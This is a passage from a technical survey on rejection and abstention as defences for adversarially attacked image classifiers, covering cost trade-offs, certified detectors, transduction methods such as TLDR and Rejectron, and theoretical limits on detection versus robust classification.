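These percentages understate the workload, since they leave out images the network would have misclassified. With the nominal 5% rule on CIFAR-10, the threshold-based detectors rejected between 9.1% and 13.0% of all clean images. The adversarially trained network rejected the most. Judging by its accuracy before and after rejection, it rejected about 7% of its correct answers rather than 5%, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues set the threshold on only 1,000 images.

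Whether 13% is too many depends on the price. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which concerns linear models, writes the quantity to minimise as

$$\hat R=E+w_r R$$

where E is the share of inputs that the model accepts and misclassifies, R is the share it rejects, and $w_r$ is the cost of a rejection relative to an error. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the threshold lowers E on clean images from 15.2% to 8.2%. It saves 6.9 points of errors for 13 points of rejections, so it is worth having on clean data if a rejection costs less than about 0.53 of an error.

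Fixing the clean rejection rate and fixing a cost are more closely related than they look. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject a given share of the right answers, the one that accepts the fewest wrong answers puts a threshold on the ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$. Chow's rule, which sets the threshold from a cost c, can be written in terms of the same ratio. If the classifier is right on a share π of all inputs, the rule accepts when

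$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}\ge\frac{(1-c)(1-\pi)}{c\,\pi}$$

With π = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.44. A defender who fixes the clean rejection rate therefore implicitly chooses a cost, and could calculate it.

Ordinary confidence gives the best possible ranking if it equals the true probability of being right, but it often doesn't. Heng and Soh found that the gap between the two largest logits usually worked better on images, and that combining this gap with distances to correctly and incorrectly classified training images worked better still. Their tests used sketches, altered photographs and unfamiliar classes, but no attacks. The lemma assumes that the two densities are fixed, whereas an attacker makes wrong answers look like right ones.

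Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Here, this is the probability that a random correctly classified clean image has higher confidence than a random successful adversarial example. Stutz and colleagues argue that AUC is of little practical use because it averages over every threshold, including those that reject a large share of correct answers. It was misleading in their own SVHN results, where CCAT with ρ = 1 had a higher AUC than with ρ = 6 (0.74 versus 0.64) but also a higher confidence-thresholded robust error (43.0% versus 32.8%). AUC also includes only successful attacks, so it doesn't measure how many attacks succeed. Heng and Soh's main measure, the area under a curve of error against the share of inputs accepted, also averages over operating points that a particular user might never choose.

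### Who handles the rejected inputs?

The cost of a rejection depends mostly on what happens to the rejected input. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe a medical classifier that handles the easy cases and passes the difficult ones to a person. If such a system receives 10,000 images a day and rejects 13% of them, somebody has to look at 1,300. That might be a light workload for a clinic where a doctor would otherwise have read all 10,000, but a moving car can't wait for a person to review its rejected inputs. The rejection rate on clean inputs also predicts the workload only while nobody is attacking the system.

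Knowing why the system rejected an input would help a reviewer. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, distinguish inputs that are inherently ambiguous from those for which the model has too little training data. The standard rule rejects an input when the expected loss exceeds the rejection cost, while their rule rejects it when the expected regret exceeds that cost. Regret is the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true distribution.

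Suppose a blurred image really is equally likely to show a 4 or a 9. Any answer is wrong half the time, but a perfect predictor would do no better, so the regret is zero and the regret rule accepts the image. Suppose instead that the training data leave two theories equally plausible, one in which the image is certainly a 4 and one in which it is certainly a 9. Any answer still has a 50% chance of being wrong, but a perfect predictor would always be right, so the regret is 0.5. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the standard rule rejects both images and the regret rule rejects only the second. The regret rule suits a system that can collect more data, but it seems a poor choice for reading road signs, where an error is just as dangerous when the image itself is ambiguous. Franc and Paplham do not consider an attacker.

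Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues make a similar distinction using conformal prediction, which tests each possible label against earlier examples and keeps those that are plausible enough. With two classes, the system answers if one label remains, rejects the input as ambiguous if both remain, and rejects it as novel if neither does. They also recommend plotting the error rate of accepted answers against the rejection rate so that users can choose an acceptable trade-off. The method guarantees its error rates when new inputs are exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning every ordering of the examples is equally likely. An attacker's inputs break that assumption, making both the guaranteed error rate and the stated reason for a rejection unreliable.

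## Where can abstention bring a real gain?

For a fixed model facing small perturbations, Tramèr's theorems show that a detector can be about as robust at ε as the best classifier is at ε/2, but no more, if running time doesn't matter. Reaching this limit with a practical amount of computation would be one real gain. Larger gains require changing the problem, for example by assuming a weaker attacker or giving the defender more information, and results proved for the changed problem don't automatically apply to the original.

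### Certified detectors

The abstain-class detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues comes close to the limit and has a mathematical guarantee, which relies on interval bound propagation. This method bounds the values each unit in a network can take under attack. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives bounds on each class's logit that hold for any attack within the budget.

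Certifying a classifier requires proving that the true class beats every wrong class throughout these ranges, while certifying a detector only requires proving that either the true class or the abstain class does. Suppose the true class's logit lies between −1 and 6, the abstain class's between 3 and 5, and every wrong class's below 2.5. The true class might lose to a wrong one, but the abstain class never does, so the attacker can obtain only the right answer or a rejection. The method treats units as if they varied independently, which makes the ranges wider than necessary, so it may fail to certify an image that is safe.

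Tramèr compares this detector's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020).

| L∞ budget | Certified classifier | Certified detector |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | not compared |
| 8/255 | 33% | 37% |
| 16/255 | not compared | 32% |

At the same budget of 8/255, the detector protects four percentage points more images than the classifier. By the theorem, a slow detector built from the classifier would reach 39% at 8/255 and 33% at 16/255, so the practical detector is within two points of both. The gain is small because the classifier's certified accuracy falls only six points when the budget doubles. Accuracy on clean images is also poor. Baharlouei and colleagues later improved the guarantee by using several abstain classes, but certified detection at these budgets is still far from everyday use.

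### A certificate based on the margin

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, certify detection in L2 without an abstain class. They use the margin q(x), the gap between the network's two largest outputs, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the input moves. If a perturbation δ changes the class of x, the margin at the new point satisfies

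$$q(x+\delta)\le \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2-q(x)$$

If a classifier has Lipschitz constant L, each unit of distance the input moves changes the gap between two outputs by at most √2·L. An attacker with budget ε must first reduce the clean image's margin, q(x), to zero, so the wrong class can end up with a margin of at most √2·Lε − q(x). The defender doesn't know q(x), but it is never negative, so rejecting every input with a margin below √2·Lε catches every successful attack within the budget.

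On SortNet, a network designed to have L = 1, this rule rejected 10.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. The rule does not reduce robust error with detection, because a clean image passes only if its margin is at least √2·Lε, and no attack within the budget can change the class of such an image. Its advantage is that it also flags attacks on images near the boundary, which it would reject even without an attack.

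Halving the threshold would recover Tramèr's factor of two. If the detector accepted a wrong answer at a threshold of √2·Lε/2, then by the inequality the clean image's margin would be below that threshold, so the detector would have rejected the clean image too. At a budget of 1.0, this would cut the share of clean images rejected from 95% to 58.5%, and every correctly classified image that the detector still accepted would be safe. The test takes only one pass through the network.

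These rejection rates need checking, however. The standard certified radius of a classifier is q(x)/(√2·L), so rejecting inputs with a radius below ε should be equivalent to Zhang and colleagues' rule. Yet they report that the radius version rejects 22% of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and 59% at 0.3, about twice as many as their own rule does. The two calculations presumably use different constants, and the guarantee depends on using the right one.

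For ordinary networks, known values of L are too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate L near each input. Their simpler detector runs a ten-step attack from the input z to a nearby point z′ and compares the margins of z's predicted class at the two points. With the estimate substituted, the rejection rule becomes

$$q(z)+q(z')\le q(z)-q(z')$$

which holds exactly when q(z′) ≤ 0, that is, when the attack changes the class or produces a tie. This is essentially CPR with a consistency radius as large as the attacker's whole budget. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it rejected every attacked image in the tests, along with 29.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5.

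Zhang and colleagues count 76.4% of the successful attacks at 0.1 as certified, meaning the local estimate was large enough for the proof to apply. Checking this requires the clean original, which a defender never sees, so the percentage describes the attacks in the experiment and doesn't guarantee anything about a new input. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack only raised the wrong class's margin, whereas the attack Chen and colleagues designed for CPR also targeted the end point of the defender's search.

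### The factor of two without a proof

The gain seems fairly easy to get if the defender doesn't need a guarantee. In *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks at a budget of 4/255 and rejected any input for which PGD found a nearby input that the network classified differently. They then attacked this detector at 8/255, using a loss that accounts for rejection.

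| Dataset and network | Classifier trained and attacked at 8/255 | Classifier trained and attacked at 4/255 | Detector trained at 4/255, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

The detector's result almost exactly matches the classifier's at half the budget, as the theorem would predict for a perfect search. The 17-point gain in the second row overstates the benefit, because 42.9% is a weak result for such a large network. The nine-point gain in the first row is more believable, and CPR gained about as much under the attacks of Chen and colleagues. All of this evidence comes from gradient attacks, so a better attack could still reduce the gain.

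### When computation is limited

Some tasks might have a fast robust detector but no fast robust classifier. Known hardness results for robust classification, including one in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019), don't rule out such a task, but they don't prove that one exists.

Computational hardness can also limit the attacker. Garg and colleagues construct a task for which harmful small perturbations exist, but no attacker can find them in reasonable time without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption.

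A digital signature shows how a detector could benefit. Suppose a camera signs every photograph with a secret key, and the detector rejects any photograph that doesn't match its signature. An attacker who changed a single pixel would need a new signature but couldn't compute one. However, signatures are short and often cover only a 256-bit summary of the image. Far more CIFAR-10 images lie within 4/255 of a given image than there are possible summaries, so many altered images must share the original's signature, although nobody knows how to find one.

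Robust error with detection counts those images as successful attacks because it uses the worst perturbation, whether or not anyone could find it. The detector may fail badly by that measure, so the theorem doesn't turn it into a robust classifier, but it is secure in practice. However, it also rejects every genuine photograph from a camera without a key. Confidence thresholds offer no comparable protection.

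### Seeing the test inputs first

A defender who can look at a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering has information that a fixed classifier lacks. Using test inputs in this way is called transduction. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, combine it with abstention, in the following order:

1. The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from a distribution P.
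2. An attacker who knows h, P, the training data and the algorithm chooses n test inputs, with no limit on how they may differ from ordinary ones.
3. The learner sees the test inputs without labels and decides which to reject.

They first prove a guarantee for test inputs drawn from an arbitrary distribution Q, and then a similar one for this attacker. With high probability,

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{reject }x]+\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{accept and misclassify }x]\le \tilde O\big(\sqrt{d/n}\big)$$

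Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the permitted classifiers can label in every possible way, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. For intervals on a line, d is 2, so with 20,000 examples √(d/n) is 0.01, whereas d/n, the usual rate when training and test inputs come from the same source, is 0.0001. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable here.

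The guarantee limits the rejection rate on ordinary inputs, which come from P, but the rejection rate on test inputs, which come from Q, can be much higher. The rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 30% of test inputs come from an unfamiliar source and the rest from P, the learner may have to reject slightly more than 30% of them.

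The Rejectron algorithm repeatedly looks for another permitted classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many accepted test inputs. It then rejects every input on which the two disagree. Once it finds no such classifier, h must be right on nearly all the remaining inputs. The true labelling rule is a permitted classifier that agrees with h on the training data, so if h still made many mistakes, the search would not have ended.

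Both abstention and access to the test inputs are essential here. An attacker who finds a single mistake can fill the test set with copies of it, and a detector that judges each input separately would accept them all. When Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with handwritten letters, a version of their algorithm rejected mostly the planted letters and remained accurate on the others.

The main guarantee assumes that some permitted classifier labels everything correctly. If the best permitted classifier mislabels a share η of the training and test inputs, no method can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η, or about 10% when η = 1%. For a deep network with millions of weights, d is usually far larger than the number of training images, so the bound isn't useful. URejectron, a variant that doesn't use training labels to decide what to reject, had a robust accuracy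 of only 14.5% on CIFAR-10 when Palumbo and colleagues attacked it.

### Adding a perturbation budget

For small perturbations, Palumbo and colleagues prove that transduction with rejection gives an error of about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, if some permitted classifier is perfectly robust at 2ε/3. A comparable earlier result for transduction without rejection requires perfect robustness at 2ε. If a permitted classifier is perfectly robust to perturbations of up to 16/255, transduction alone covers attacks of 8/255, while adding rejection could cover 24/255.

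The proof considers the point one-third of the way from the clean image to the attacked one. Suppose the classifier is correct at that point and everywhere within ε/3 of it. The attacked image is at most 2ε/3 from that point, so the regions of radius ε/3 around the two share at least one point. If the classifier gives the same answer throughout the region around the attacked image, that answer must be correct, because the classifier is correct at the shared point. Otherwise, the detector rejects the image.

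However, the learner doesn't know where the intermediate point is, so it looks for a classifier that would work wherever the point might be. This search is guaranteed to succeed only under the same strong condition that transduction alone requires, and the threefold gain depends on the search succeeding.

The practical version, TLDR, runs adversarial training on the training set and the new test inputs, using its own predictions as labels for the test inputs. It then rejects any input whose class PGD can change within a quarter of the perturbation budget. The defender must retrain for every batch of inputs, so the method suits large batches that don't need immediate predictions.

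Attacking it also takes a lot of computation, because the model changes in response to the attacked inputs. Palumbo and colleagues adapted the GMSA attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021). GMSA repeatedly simulates the defender's training and adjusts the perturbations to fool the simulated models. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a small network for TLDR.

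| Defence | Share of inputs rejected | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | none | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training, with rejection | 38.4% | 63.4% |
| TADV (transduction, no rejection) | none | 54.1% |
| URejectron | 0% | 14.5% |
| TLDR | 20.8% | 73.9% |

With a larger network, TLDR reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.1% and 42.7% for the best ordinary classifiers in the comparison. TLDR's figures count rejected attacks as successes for the classifier. The larger network rejected 11.1% of inputs on CIFAR-10, so it may have labelled as few as 70.5% correctly, about the same as the best ordinary classifier. The measure is also more lenient than robust error with detection, because once the attacker perturbs an image, it no longer matters whether TLDR would have rejected the clean version.

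The test inputs seem to contribute little. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports an ablation in which leaving them out of training lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 73.9% to 72.5% and raised it slightly on MNIST. Without them, the model is an adversarially trained network with rejection, yet the same kind of network scored 63.4% when attacked directly.

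The most likely reason is secrecy. TLDR trains with private randomness after the attacker has chosen the inputs, so the attacker can only test attacks on imitations of the final network. The ablation without rejection fits this explanation. Robust accuracy was 51.6% with or without the test inputs, compared with 44.8% under direct attack. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 2024 paper also reports 45.8% for an adversarially trained network with rejection, in a comparison of attack losses. In any case, a defender whose weights are fixed and known to the attacker cannot expect TLDR's results.

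### Random directions and patches

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who moves an image's features, the numbers a network computes just before its final decision. The attacker can move them any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace, such as a random line through the starting point. This models networks in which a tiny change to the image can move the features a long way.

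They prove that this attacker succeeds with significant probability on at least one class against every classifier without an abstain option. Roughly, if two images from different classes move very far in the same direction, the distance between their starting points hardly matters. The classifier will usually give both the same label, which must be wrong for one of them.

A detector can instead reject features that are far from every training example. In three dimensions, a random line through one point passes within 1 unit of a target 10 units away about once in 200 tries. In ten dimensions, the chance is below one in a billion. Abstention therefore makes a large difference if the classes are well separated. But this result assumes that the direction is random, and an attacker who can follow gradients will choose one that leads to the wrong class.

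Adversarial patches are outside Tramèr's theorem for another reason, which is that patch size is not a metric. A patch attack can change a small block of pixels by any amount, and its size is the number of pixels in the block. Suppose one 5 × 5 patch changes the top left corner of a 32 × 32 image and a second changes the bottom right. Each has a size of 25, so the triangle inequality would allow a combined size of at most 50. But the smallest single square covering both changes is the whole image, with 1,024 pixels.

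Tramèr's slow classifier might therefore accept an image that differs from the original by two patches, even though the detector is only known to resist one. If the detector resists any two patches at once, the proof works and the classifier resists one. The theorem as stated doesn't cover patches, but there is no proof that detecting them is much easier than classifying correctly despite them.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

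*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) considers a learner that receives a stream of T inputs, some ordinary and some chosen by an attacker. The learner answers or abstains on each input and then sees the true label, but it never finds out which inputs came from the attacker. Every wrong answer counts as an error, while an abstention counts as an error only if the input was ordinary.

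Abstaining clearly helps when the unknown rule is a threshold on a line, with negative labels below it and positive ones above. An attacker can keep choosing points between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive, making a learner that must answer err every time, whereas one that abstains in that gap never errs. The k-th ordinary input falls in the gap only if it is closer to the threshold than all earlier ordinary inputs on its side, which has a probability of at most 2/k. Over a million inputs, the learner therefore abstains on fewer than 30 ordinary inputs on average.

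Other rules are harder to learn. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, the total error grows only with the logarithm of T for a fixed VC dimension. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge, some classes with a VC dimension of 1 force an error of order √T, or about 1,000 in a million inputs if we ignore constants. Their proof divides the stream into about √T blocks and puts ordinary inputs in only one, so the learner cannot tell which abstentions will count as errors. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, they give an algorithm with an error of about T^(2/3), or 10,000 in a million inputs.

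These results assume correct labels. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrects some of the earlier proofs and extends the analysis to noisy labels for threshold rules. The simple strategy above fails with noisy labels because one false label can put the gap in the wrong place. An image classifier in use faces a further difficulty because it doesn't receive the correct label after each input.

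### Deciding from many samples

In *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025) study a detector that receives n samples and must decide which of two known distributions they came from. An attacker may have replaced some of the samples. Abstaining counts as an error only if no samples were replaced. Their detector answers only if the observed frequencies are close to those expected under one of the distributions.

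Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and an attacker can replace a random 40% of the tosses. If the true rate is 30%, the attacker can raise the share of heads to about 58%. A detector that must answer and uses a 50% threshold would then wrongly choose 70%, while one that answers only when the share is within five points of 30% or 70% would abstain.

With enough tosses, the detector that must answer fails once the attacker controls about 29% of them, because the attacker can then make either coin show half heads. Abstaining with very narrow bands again doubles this limit, to about 57%, where the attacker can make one coin fully imitate the other.

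Managoli and colleagues also work out how fast each kind of error can shrink as n grows. Under the weaker two of their three attack models, in which the attacker can replace only randomly chosen samples, one detector achieves the best possible rates against attacks on both hypotheses at once. Their analysis requires known distributions and many samples per decision, whereas an image classifier usually has one image and only examples to learn from.
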